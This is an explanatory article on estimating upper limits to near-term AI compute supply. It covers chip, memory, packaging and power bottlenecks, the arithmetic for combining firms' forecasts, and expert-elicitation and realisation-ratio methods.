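# Estimating the limits of near-term AI compute supply by asking the firms that build it

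## What AI compute supply is and why firms are asked about it

AI compute supply is the AI computing capacity that firms can make, install and power in a given period. Nearly all of it comes from specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators, that perform enormous numbers of arithmetic operations in parallel. Companies use these chips to train and run AI models. A handful of firms make the chips and their components, and a somewhat larger group builds the data centres that house them. Most of these firms need years to add capacity, so what they have already built, ordered and scheduled largely determines how much AI computing power can exist one to five years from now.

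Researchers estimate that amount by collecting numbers from the firms themselves, either through interviews and questionnaires or from earnings calls, orders and applications for grid power. Expert elicitation is a planned way of getting numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. It is called firm-level elicitation when the respondents represent or work at the firms whose capacity is being estimated.

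People who forecast AI progress use the resulting limits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists bottlenecks in data or energy as one way progress could slow before 2030. In the more hopeful ending of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario about European AI policy, Europe triples its 5% share of the world's AI compute by 2031. Most of the gain comes only in 2030 and 2031 because large data centres take years to build.

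Grid planners need the same limits, and their mistakes can reach electricity bills. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor traced up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, while some observers blamed the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts. American export-control officials face a narrower version of the problem. Their licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, requires proof that exports to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers, and nobody can prove that without an estimate of total capacity. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that publishes much of the open data on AI hardware.)

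### From wafer to power connection

Nvidia designs its Blackwell processors and sends the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, which prints the circuits onto 12-inch silicon discs called wafers. Each wafer yields dozens of usable logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for wafers this advanced, and phone and computer makers compete for the same wafers. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, or EUV tools, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Google, Amazon and AMD also send their designs to TSMC. Huawei cannot because of US export controls, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain that produced about 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

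The logic die needs fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies and is the most expensive component of the finished chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it and ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic die in a packaging process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). A failure at this step can ruin both the logic and the memory. In the methodology for its data on chip components, Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer and about eight more for packaging, final assembly and testing.

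Assemblers then mount the chips on circuit boards in servers, with networking and cooling equipment around them. The boards have their own supply chain, which is largely Chinese. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel described TSMC asking circuit-board makers and memory companies whether they had capacity to match Nvidia's orders before committing its own capacity. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry.

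Most of the servers go to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Companies often use compute that another company owns. For example, Anthropic uses the largest known AI data centre by power, which Amazon owns, in New Carlisle, Indiana.

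No small group of firms controls the last stage, electric power. A site needs a connection from the local utility or grid operator, and the wait for one has pushed many developers to burn natural gas in turbines on site. Patel says a good part of Google's 2026 capital spending is deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Chips, buildings and power add to supply only when combined, so the scarcest stage limits the total.

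### Units and present scale

Chipmakers measure capacity in wafers per month. Industry analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Each range describes capacity at one moment, so it is easy to misuse when estimating a year's output. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, TSMC could have packaged about 645,000 wafers in 2025. Multiplying the December 2025 midpoint by twelve gives 840,000, which is 30% too high.

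Chips differ so much in computing power that the number of wafers is a poor measure of it, so analysts convert to H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion matters most when a new generation of chips arrives. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power it shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

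However, this unit is based on chips' specifications on paper and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI built an index that includes both, and by that measure the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Data-centre developers and utilities measure capacity in gigawatts (GW), but their figures can cover the rated power of the chips alone, of all the computing equipment, or of the whole site including cooling. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* gives 15.1 GW of computing equipment for 96 large AI sites in late November 2026, but 19.6 GW for the same sites with cooling and other overheads. The amount of computing power per gigawatt also varies. OpenAI has disclosed 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts to 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents.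 That is roughly 500,000 per gigawatt at the first date and 900,000 at the second. Converting a limit in gigawatts into a limit on computing power therefore requires an assumption about which chips are installed.

Annual output should also be distinguished from installed stock. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024. If a stock triples in a year, two thirds of it is less than a year old at the end, so a limit on next year's production is close to a limit on all the compute available.

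Rated capacity exceeds usable output at every stage. Some dies on each wafer fail. Finished chips can sit in warehouses. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably awaiting permission for sale to China. In working data centres, idle time and maintenance keep average power draw at 60–80% of capacity.

The latest count in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, from around the end of November 2026, is 99 sites with 20.4 GW, including cooling. In September, when the database covered 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* that they held 44% of global AI compute. If that share is still about right and also applies to power, the world has roughly 46 GW. Two other estimates add up to a similar total, about 50 GW. Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, and Patel expected the United States alone to add about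 20 GW in 2026. Both totals are rough, and the second mixes chips sold with data centres built. The latest solid figure for computing capacity, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, is 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. The stock is now well above that, because the capacity that chip makers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

### Lead times

A lead time is the delay between deciding to expand and the first useful output. The estimates below come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI of how quickly AI companies can scale up.

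| Step | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips from existing production | about 6 months | negotiation and delivery |
| Data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years | construction and fitting out |
| Data centre of more than 1 GW | 1–3 years | several buildings, in phases |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years | construction |
| Major upgrade of an existing chip factory | about 2 years | 12–18 months for tools to arrive, then installation and ramp-up |
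| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | permits, about 3 years of construction, ramp-up |

Other sources give different numbers, partly because they measure between different start and end points. Patel counts only construction, and estimates two to three years for a chip factory and under one year for a data centre, with Amazon's fastest taking eight months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation. Epoch AI counts from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for a factory to somewhere between the first chips and full production, and admits that both points are vague. Exceptional effort also shortens build times, as when Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

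All the estimates agree, though, that chip factories take longer to build than data centres, which is what makes it possible to estimate near-term limits. A leading-edge factory that nobody has begun to plan by December 2026 is unlikely to produce much before 2031. Output in 2028 has to come from factories that already exist or are under construction, using tools that ASML and others have delivered or will deliver soon, and an estimator can in principle list these factories and tools. Next year's supply is even more constrained because customers have already claimed most of the wafers and memory. Patel says that Google asked TSMC for much more capacity in late 2025, and that TSMC replied that it was sold out, could perhaps offer 5–10% more for 2026, and could otherwise discuss 2027. He admits that he pieced this story together from order data, but one would expect such a refusal given the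 lead times.

Firms can increase AI chip output without waiting out the lead time for new factories and machines. The quickest way is to take capacity from other products, and for some years AI chip production grew partly by displacing phone and PC chips at the same factories. Patel thinks most of the capacity that could be taken this way is gone, now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Better yields and faster tools also raise output without a new building, so an estimate that counts only buildings and machines will be too low.

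### Why outsiders have to ask

Much of the information about the items on this list is private. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures above come from analysts. Memory makers do not consistently report HBM sales separately, so Epoch AI has to infer the size of the market from scattered remarks and estimates of market share. Chip designers do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, and most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. Data centres are easier to observe, and researchers track them with satellite images and building permits.

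Outsiders can estimate much of past production from public figures. TSMC publishes its revenue from 3-nanometre wafers, one of the two advanced types that the leading AI chips use. Dividing $8.01 billion for the fourth quarter of that year by an estimated $20,000 a wafer gives 400,000 wafers, and SemiAnalysis independently arrived at 385,000. There are no revenue figures yet for 2028, so estimating production then requires knowing when tools will be delivered, what yields engineers expect from a new process, how firm customers' orders are and whether a building is behind schedule. Few people outside the firms have this information.

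The obvious alternative to asking firms is to extend the trend in new capacity, which has grown steadily at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But that trend doesn't show which input will run short next, and the shortage has moved from CoWoS to power and then back to chips. Micron's executive vice president said in December 2025 that the gap between memory demand and supply was the worst in 25 years in the industry. By May 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was calling chip production a binding constraint in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). The same analysis found that demand had exceeded many chip manufacturers' own forecasts, which is a reason for caution about relying on firms instead of trends.

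### Plans, expectations and ceilings

How useful a firm's number is depends on which question the firm thought it was answering. Suppose a memory maker's plan, approved by its board, is to have production lines for 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. The project manager knows that one clean room is late and privately expects 85,000. If a customer offered tomorrow to pay for everything in advance, at any price, the engineers might be able to reach 120,000, but the tools needed to go higher could not arrive in time. Only the last figure is a ceiling, meaning a level that supply is very unlikely to exceed by a given date under stated assumptions about money and policy.

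Firms' plans can be lower or higher than the most they could build. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC announced plans in January 2026 to spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and that customers kept asking for more. That budget reflects how much demand TSMC was willing to bet on. Patel says that chip suppliers in general, having lived through booms and busts, have not tried to expand as fast as they could. Such a firm's plan is below its limit, so an estimate that treats the plan as the limit will be too low if the firm decides early enough to expand faster. Cloud companies' plans, by contrast, often overstate the capacity that will arrive, and may even exceed what anyone could build. Patel says that several of these companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have data-centre delays, and that some providers are not delivering all the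 capacity they promised.

The ceiling is also the hardest of the three numbers to get. A firm's plan is in its budget, and someone on the project has a view of what will really happen, but the firm may never have had a reason to work out what it would do with unlimited money. The ceiling also depends on conditions outside the firm, such as whether its suppliers would get unlimited money too, or whether governments would waive permits. An interviewer who doesn't state those conditions will get a different ceiling from each respondent.

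For the coming year, what a firm plans to make is usually close to the most it could make, because almost nothing that isn't already under way can be finished in time. If Patel's account is right, Google could get only 5–10% more from TSMC in that time, however much it spent. For 2030, there is still time to order tools and start buildings, so a firm's current plan is a much poorer guide to the most it could make.

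## How firms' answers are combined into a ceiling

No single firm knows how many gigawatts of AI capacity the world could add by 2028, because each knows only its own part of the supply chain, such as a memory maker's production lines or a utility's substations. The estimator has to convert each firm's answer into gigawatts and then find the stage that allows the fewest.

### The calculation

Each stage of the supply chain, labelled s, has its own limit in gigawatts:

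Gₛ = (C₁ₛ + C₂ₛ + C₃ₛ + …) × yₛ × aₛ ÷ rₛ

C₁ₛ is the usable capacity of the first firm in the stage over the period, C₂ₛ is that of the second firm, and so on, in whatever unit suits the stage, such as wafers. The yield, yₛ, is the fraction of this output that ends up in working chips. The share, aₛ, is the fraction that AI can get when other customers want the same output. The requirement, rₛ, is the amount of good output that one gigawatt of AI capacity needs. The ceiling for a chain of n stages is the smallest of the limits:

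G = min(G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ)

Epoch AI runs similar arithmetic in the other direction, from chips sold to wafers used. It divides the number of chips by the number that fit on a wafer, then by the yield of the logic dies (typically 50–85%) and the yield of packaging (95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS). It includes packaging yield because a failed package destroys the logic dies inside it.

The table below applies the formula to 2025. The capacities and the figure of 288 gigabytes of memory in each Nvidia B300 chip are based on Epoch AI's data. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions in round numbers: every chip is a B300 drawing 2 kilowatts of site power (so a gigawatt powers 500,000 chips), a packaging wafer holds 15 chips, a logic wafer holds the dies for 31, and memory costs $13 a gigabyte.

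| Stage | Capacity in 2025 | Yield | Share open to AI | Needed per GW | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 645,000 wafers | 95% | 100% | 33,300 wafers | 18.4 GW |
| HBM | $35 billion | 95% | 100% | $1.87 billion | 17.8 GW |
| TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre logic | 3.45 million wafers | 67% | 20% | 16,000 wafers | 28.9 GW |

Memory sets the ceiling here, but a slightly lower memory price would make packaging the limit instead. The limit also shifted from packaging to memory during 2025, which an annual total doesn't show. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter. In the fourth quarter, they used 84% of that capacity and 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

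The share open to AI is the hardest of these inputs to set. Epoch AI estimates that over the whole of 2025 the four designers used about 90% of the HBM market, 87% of CoWoS capacity and only 10% of TSMC's advanced logic. Entering those shares in the formula would roughly reproduce the year's actual output at every stage, but a ceiling should be based on the share AI chips could have used. Memory and packaging had little spare capacity, but in the table each additional tenth of TSMC's logic wafers adds about 14 GW.

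Sources disagree about how many of those wafers phone and computer makers would give up. Patel thinks AI has already taken most of what it can from them. But Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre-family wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined. AI's share had probably risen by 2026, when Patel was speaking, but an estimator who adopts his view assumes that Apple would not sell its wafer allocation at any price.

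The formula also treats the world as a single site. Suppose one site has chips for 2 GW and power for 1 GW, while another has chips for 1 GW and power for 2 GW. The totals are 3 GW of chips and 3 GW of power, but only 2 GW can run. In *Counting Real AI Capacity*, Bajarin (2026) tracks fourteen steps between ordering a chip and selling computing time on it, and notes that a fully equipped campus can earn nothing because the only crew able to certify its racks is busy elsewhere. Mismatches like these make the minimum of the worldwide totals too high as a forecast, though it is still valid as a ceiling.

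### What uncertainty does to the minimum

Suppose three stages are independent, and each is equally likely to allow 30 GW or 50 GW. Each stage averages 40 GW, but the total reaches 50 GW only if all three stages allow 50 GW, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Otherwise it is 30 GW. The expected total is therefore (7/8 × 30) + (1/8 × 50) = 32.5 GW. Averaging each stage first and then taking the minimum would give 40 GW, which is 23% too high. With five stages, the expected total drops to 30.6 GW.

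If one shared cause moves all three stages together, the total is 30 GW half the time and 50 GW half the time, and the expected minimum is 40 GW after all. Shared causes are easy to find in this industry. Investors could lose interest in AI, which would slow every stage at once, and an earthquake in Taiwan could stop TSMC's logic and packaging lines on the same day. Some stages instead pull against each other. Memory makers and TSMC both buy EUV tools from ASML, so a tool that goes to one is unavailable to the other. Two stages that always moved in opposite directions would allow 30 GW every time. (The lithography calculation avoids part of this problem by starting from the tools.)

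Correlation between stages affects a ceiling even more than an average. Suppose the ceiling is the level that supply has less than a 5% chance of exceeding, and each of five stages is equally likely to support 30 GW or 50 GW. Supply reaches 50 GW only if all five stages support it. If the stages are independent, the chance of that is about 3%, so the ceiling is 30 GW. If they move together, the chance is 50%, so the ceiling is 50 GW.

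The smallest of the stages' 95th percentiles is a safe ceiling even if the correlations between stages are unknown, though it may be higher than necessary. If memory has only a 5% chance of allowing more than 45 GW, the total has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 45 GW, because it can't exceed what memory allows. The same holds for every stage. For the same reason, leaving out a stage can make the ceiling too high but never too low, so a ceiling can still be set when the firms at some stage refuse to answer.

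### Adding the firms within a stage

Suppose three memory makers each expect to produce 100,000 wafers a month, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000. Each firm's 90th percentile, the level it has a 10% chance of exceeding, is about 112,800. Adding the three 90th percentiles gives 338,400, but the firms are unlikely to all do that well at once. The standard deviation of their total is 10,000 × √3, or about 17,300, so the 90th percentile of the total is about 322,200. The total has about a 1.3% chance of exceeding 338,400, which puts that figure close to the 99th percentile.

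Adding the firms' 90th percentiles can give a ceiling that is too low, because an expansion that is unlikely at any one firm may be quite likely across the industry. Suppose each of three firms will certainly make 100,000 wafers a month and has an independent 8% chance of opening a new line early, which would add 50,000. Each firm's 90th percentile is 100,000, because the early opening is too unlikely to affect it, and the three add up to 300,000. But the chance that at least one firm opens a line early is 22%, so the 90th percentile of the total is 350,000.

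Adding percentiles gives the right answer when all the firms' outputs move together exactly. Otherwise, the estimator needs each firm's whole distribution and an assumption about how the firms are correlated. The usual method is a simulation that draws one possible output for each firm, adds up the outputs at each stage, converts each total to gigawatts and records the smallest. The estimator repeats this many thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the recorded results. Epoch AI estimates component use in a similar way, drawing yields and other chip specifications from ranges.

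### Asking for numbers that fit the formula

A simulation needs distributions, so the interviewer should ask for percentiles, commonly the 5th, 50th and 95th. An engineer at a memory maker might give 80,000, 100,000 and 115,000 wafers a month for December 2028, which means the engineer sees a 5% chance of fewer than 80,000 and a 5% chance of more than 115,000.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise against asking only for a "best guess", because respondents may take it to mean the most likely value, the median or the mean. These can be months apart for building schedules, where long delays are more common than early finishes. A data centre's most likely opening date might be March and its average opening date June.

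Ambition distorts answers about physical quantities less than answers about goals. An interviewer can ask how many lithography tools a factory has on order, in which month each will arrive, which clean rooms are ready for them, and how long the last set took to reach full output. A respondent who wants to impress investors can easily promise to double production, but would have to invent tool orders to support that promise, and the supplier could contradict them.

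A ceiling depends on financial conditions, so the interviewer can ask how much the firm could make in 2029 at today's prices, and how much it could make if customers paid for all of it next month. The gap between the answers shows how much extra output money could buy. Firms at every stage should be asked about the same conditions. If memory makers assume full prepayment while utilities assume business as usual, the lowest ceiling will probably be for power, simply because the questions were worded differently.

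### Weighting the respondents

Estimators add the answers when SK Hynix and Micron each describe their own output. They need to weight the answers when several people estimate the same thing, for example when two SK Hynix engineers and three outside analysts all estimate SK Hynix's output for 2028.

Averaging everyone's percentiles can give badly wrong results. Cooke and his co-authors give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's, and both would reject it. Pooling the distributions instead spreads the probability over both ranges, which preserves the disagreement. In one of their real cases, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median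 of the pooled distribution was close to 200.

The simplest pool gives everyone equal weight. The argument for a more elaborate one is that many experts judge their own uncertainty poorly. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that less than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate.

#### Cooke's classical model

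Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the 1980s, weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does, or soon will. For AI compute, they might cover the next quarter's revenue from 3-nanometre wafers or the number of EUV tools that ASML will ship.

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question, which creates four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% above the highest figure. The analyst measures the departure from this pattern with

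T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

where N is the number of questions, sₖ is the fraction of answers that fell in bin k, pₖ is the expected fraction, and the sum runs over the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With ten questions, an expert has a T of 2.1 and a score of 0.55 if five of the true answers fall in each middle bin and none fall outside them. An overconfident expert has a T of 15.0 and a score of 0.0018 if three true answers fall below the expert's range, three fall above it and two fall in each middle bin.

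The model weights each firm by its calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the calibration score is below a cut-off, the weight is zero. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the highest combined score. By Cooke and his co-authors' rule of thumb, halving the width of a range only roughly doubles its information score, so narrow ranges can't make up for a 300-fold difference in calibration.

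#### SHELF and IDEA

Other protocols rely more on discussion. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, experts first write down their judgements privately. A facilitator then leads a discussion until the group agrees on one distribution that an impartial observer could hold after hearing everyone. This agreement replaces a weighting formula.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and make a private estimate, discuss the group's answers, then estimate privately again. The analyst averages the second-round estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used the protocol to judge whether social-science findings would replicate. According to that paper, asking for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate is meant to reduce overconfidence, and other parts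 of the protocol keep one person from dominating. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) applied the protocol to natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, and blamed the low use of structured protocols on a lack of worked examples.

Discussion could help within one firm, where a factory manager may know of a delay that the planning department doesn't. But competitors such as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would risk trouble under competition law if they discussed their future output with each other, so an estimator would have to question them separately.

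#### Whether performance weighting works

Most of the direct evidence comes from Cooke's own database of past studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which his method scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 cases. But the comparison favoured his method, both because it used Cooke's own scoring formula and because it tested the method on the same questions that had set the weights.

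Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi removed the second advantage by setting the weights on 80% of the calibration questions in 49 later studies and testing them on the rest. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the studies because it gave narrower ranges. Its average score for statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. Narrower ranges may not be worth that loss of accuracy when estimating a ceiling, because a range that is too narrow at the top would set the ceiling too low.

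The same paper compares how close the medians came to the truth. The simple average of experts' medians had an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median. These ratios imply that the equally weighted pool's error was only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for whole distributions and pooling them correctly, which requires no calibration questions.

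Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which combined human and computer forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States, found that the effect of performance weights on forecasts of deaths depended on how the researchers filled in missing predictions. With one method, the weights improved the computer models' combined forecast and made the human one worse, while with another they did the opposite.

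There are also too few calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) summarises a 2015 criticism by Bolger and Rowe, who argued that ten questions can't establish whether an expert is calibrated. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, more than any executive at a memory maker will give.

Extra questions help less if one event can affect all the answers. The classical model assumes that the questions are independent, but a surge in demand for AI would raise wafer revenue, memory sales and tool orders together, and an expert who missed the surge would be wrong on all of them. Calleo (2026) measured the effect in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In simulations with dependent questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected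 up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they depend on a model of how the questions are related, and in the real studies, changing that model changed the verdicts on individual experts.

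For AI compute, a sensible default is to pool the experts' distributions with equal weights. Calibration questions are still worth asking, because even ten of them can reveal an expert whose ranges miss the truth most of the time. But they won't identify someone with a motive to mislead. A sales executive might predict next quarter's wafer revenue perfectly and still exaggerate the output planned for 2029.

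### Correcting plans by what happened to earlier plans

Comparing a firm's past plans with what it delivered can show whether it tends to exaggerate or to be too cautious, whatever the reason. The realisation ratio is the amount delivered divided by the amount planned. If a firm has usually delivered 80% of what it planned two years ahead, an estimator can multiply its latest two-year plan by 0.8.

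Australia has the best-documented precedent. Every quarter the Australian Bureau of Statistics asks private firms how much they have spent on buildings and equipment and how much they expect to spend. It publishes seven estimates for each financial year, which runs from July to June. The first comes out about four months before the year begins, and the seventh contains only actual spending. Dividing the seventh estimate by an earlier one shows how far firms' spending departed from what they had expected at that point, as *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009) explains.

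The bureau's first estimate for 2025–26, in *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, December 2024*, was A$148.0 billion. Newsquawk's *Australian Private Capital Expenditure for 2025-26* gives the final figure as A$210.0 billion, so the realisation ratio was 210.0 ÷ 148.0 = 1.42. The first estimate for the previous year was 1.8% lower, at about A$145.4 billion. CME Group (2025) gives that year's final figure as A$188.8 billion, for a ratio of 1.30.

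Firms normally spend well above their first estimate. In CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure*, which compiles the bureau's data, the median ratio of actual spending to first estimates from 1989 to 2020 is 1.265. The ratios range from 0.97, for the year ending June 2013, to 1.59, for the year ending June 2006. The typical ratio is higher for equipment (1.42) than for buildings (1.12). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2013) suggests that firms may leave out the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and that small firms may report only the spending they feel sure of.

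A forecaster who knew this history in early 2025 could have multiplied the planned A$148.0 billion by 1.265 and predicted A$187 billion. This would have been a much better forecast than the raw plan, but it would have failed as a ceiling because actual spending was A$23 billion higher. Multiplying a plan by an average or median ratio can only give a central estimate, since the ratio of actual to planned spending is by definition above its median in half of all years.

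The same thing may be happening again. The bureau's *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, March 2026* implies a first estimate of about A$158 billion for 2026–27. Multiplying that by the median ratio gives A$200 billion. By August 2026, two months into the financial year, firms' plans had already reached about that amount. The bureau's *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June* (2026) attributes the latest increase to data centres and renewable energy.

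A ceiling has to use the highest ratio on record. Applying that ratio, 1.59, to the first estimate for 2026–27 gives A$251 billion. The chance that the next year's ratio would beat the highest of 32 would be 1 in 33, or about 3%, if all years were alike. But the bureau found that ratios rise when the economy improves, because firms underestimate how much their own plans will grow, and fall in a downturn. Ratios for equipment outside mining, the category that includes servers, reached 1.90 in 2022. An estimator setting a ceiling during a boom should therefore give most attention to the ratios from earlier booms.

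More elaborate corrections haven't helped much. The Reserve Bank tested five methods, including a five-year average, the previous year's ratio and a regression that used a survey of business conditions, on data it had not used to fit them. The plain long-run average generally did best. The statistics bureau had already dropped its own projections based on a five-year average. Such an average in effect estimates the ratio two and a half years ago, so it misses turning points.

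Even correcting by the long-run average sometimes failed badly. For mining buildings and structures in 2005–06, the corrected first forecast was less than half of what firms eventually spent. The bank's published error bands were also too narrow to set a ceiling. For equipment, they covered roughly 60–70% of past outcomes, so if the errors are symmetrical, spending would exceed the top of the band about one year in six.

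Ratios from Australian firms don't transfer directly to AI compute. The survey covers spending in current prices, so inflation alone can push a ratio above 1, which isn't a problem for a ratio of delivered to planned gigawatts. Companies announcing data centres to investors also have more reason to exaggerate than firms filling in a confidential form for a statistics office. And plans made at the height of a boom can fall short. The largest first estimate that CEIC records up to 2021 was A$165.9 billion for 2012–13, the year with the lowest ratio.

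An estimator should also avoid correcting a number twice. If an engineer's 95th percentile already allows for delays, multiplying it by a ratio that reflects past delays will make the ceiling too low. The estimator should apply that ratio to the firm's plan instead. Past ratios also reflect only the prices and policies that firms actually faced, so an estimator can't use them to predict what a memory maker would do if customers paid for five years of output in advance. That estimate still has to be based on tools, buildings and delivery dates.

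### Counting the same gigawatt twice

A realisation ratio also gives the wrong answer if the plans overlap. Suppose developers ask utilities for 100 GW of grid connections, but 40 GW of that is duplicates, because developers often apply in several places for a single project. If they build half of the remaining 60 GW, they add 30 GW. Applying the same one-half ratio to all 100 GW would give 50 GW, which is two thirds too high.

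An estimator can just as easily make the opposite mistake and correct for duplicates twice. In this example the developers have built 30% of everything they requested, and a historical record might show only that figure, which already allows for duplicates. An estimator who removed the 40 GW of duplicates and then applied the 30% to the remaining 60 GW would get 18 GW instead of 30 GW. The estimator should either remove the duplicates and use the completion rate for separate projects, or leave them in and use the rate for raw requests.

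The 30 GW is a central estimate, so it must be raised to serve as a ceiling. If duplicates might account for as little as 30 GW, leaving 70 GW of projects, and developers might build as much as 70% of those, the upper limit is 70 × 0.7 = 49 GW. Texas applies its own discount to requests for power, and chip customers have a similar incentive to order more than they need when supplies are short.

Firms at different points in the chain can also report the same capacity. Amazon, as owner, and Anthropic, as user, could both truthfully list the data centre in New Carlisle. Chip orders also overlap. Epoch AI assigns 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 to Google for its TPUs, while JP Morgan assigns 96,000 to Broadcom, Google's partner in making them. Most of these are the same wafers, so adding Google's figure to Broadcom's would count them twice. It is safer to count each stage at one physical point, such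 as the packaging line for chips or the grid connection for power.

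## Interviews and compulsory questionnaires

Nobody appears to have published a formal elicitation covering the whole AI supply chain. One of the broader attempts to question firms directly came in 2024, when the US Secretary of Energy's advisory board consulted hyperscalers, data-centre developers, equipment makers, utilities and grid operators about how the country could power AI and data centres.

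The board found that developers were asking for grid connections of 300 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) with lead times of one to three years, about as long as it takes to build a data centre of that size. It also found that outsiders could not see companies' expansion plans, and that some requests were speculative or duplicated others.

These answers couldn't produce a ceiling because they describe what developers wanted, which may be more or less than utilities could deliver. Suppose utilities hold 60 requests of 300 to 1,000 MW each, or 18 to 60 GW in total. Even without duplicates, that total wouldn't show how much the utilities could connect by 2027. The board would have had to ask every utility how much it could connect by then, under the same assumptions about money and permits, and the result would still have been a limit for the power stage alone. The board didn't need a ceiling, because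 its job was to recommend ways of meeting the demand.

### What former employees know

Investors pay for more candid answers. Companies called expert networks arrange paid interviews with people who have worked in an industry, often former employees of the firms an investor is researching. Some also sell libraries of transcripts. In autumn 2024 the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha published an analysis of more than 100 interviews about AI chips. Some came from the library of the research company AlphaSense, and the newsletter's author conducted others. The author then narrowed the set to 35 experts by seniority and field of work. Eleven had worked at Nvidia.

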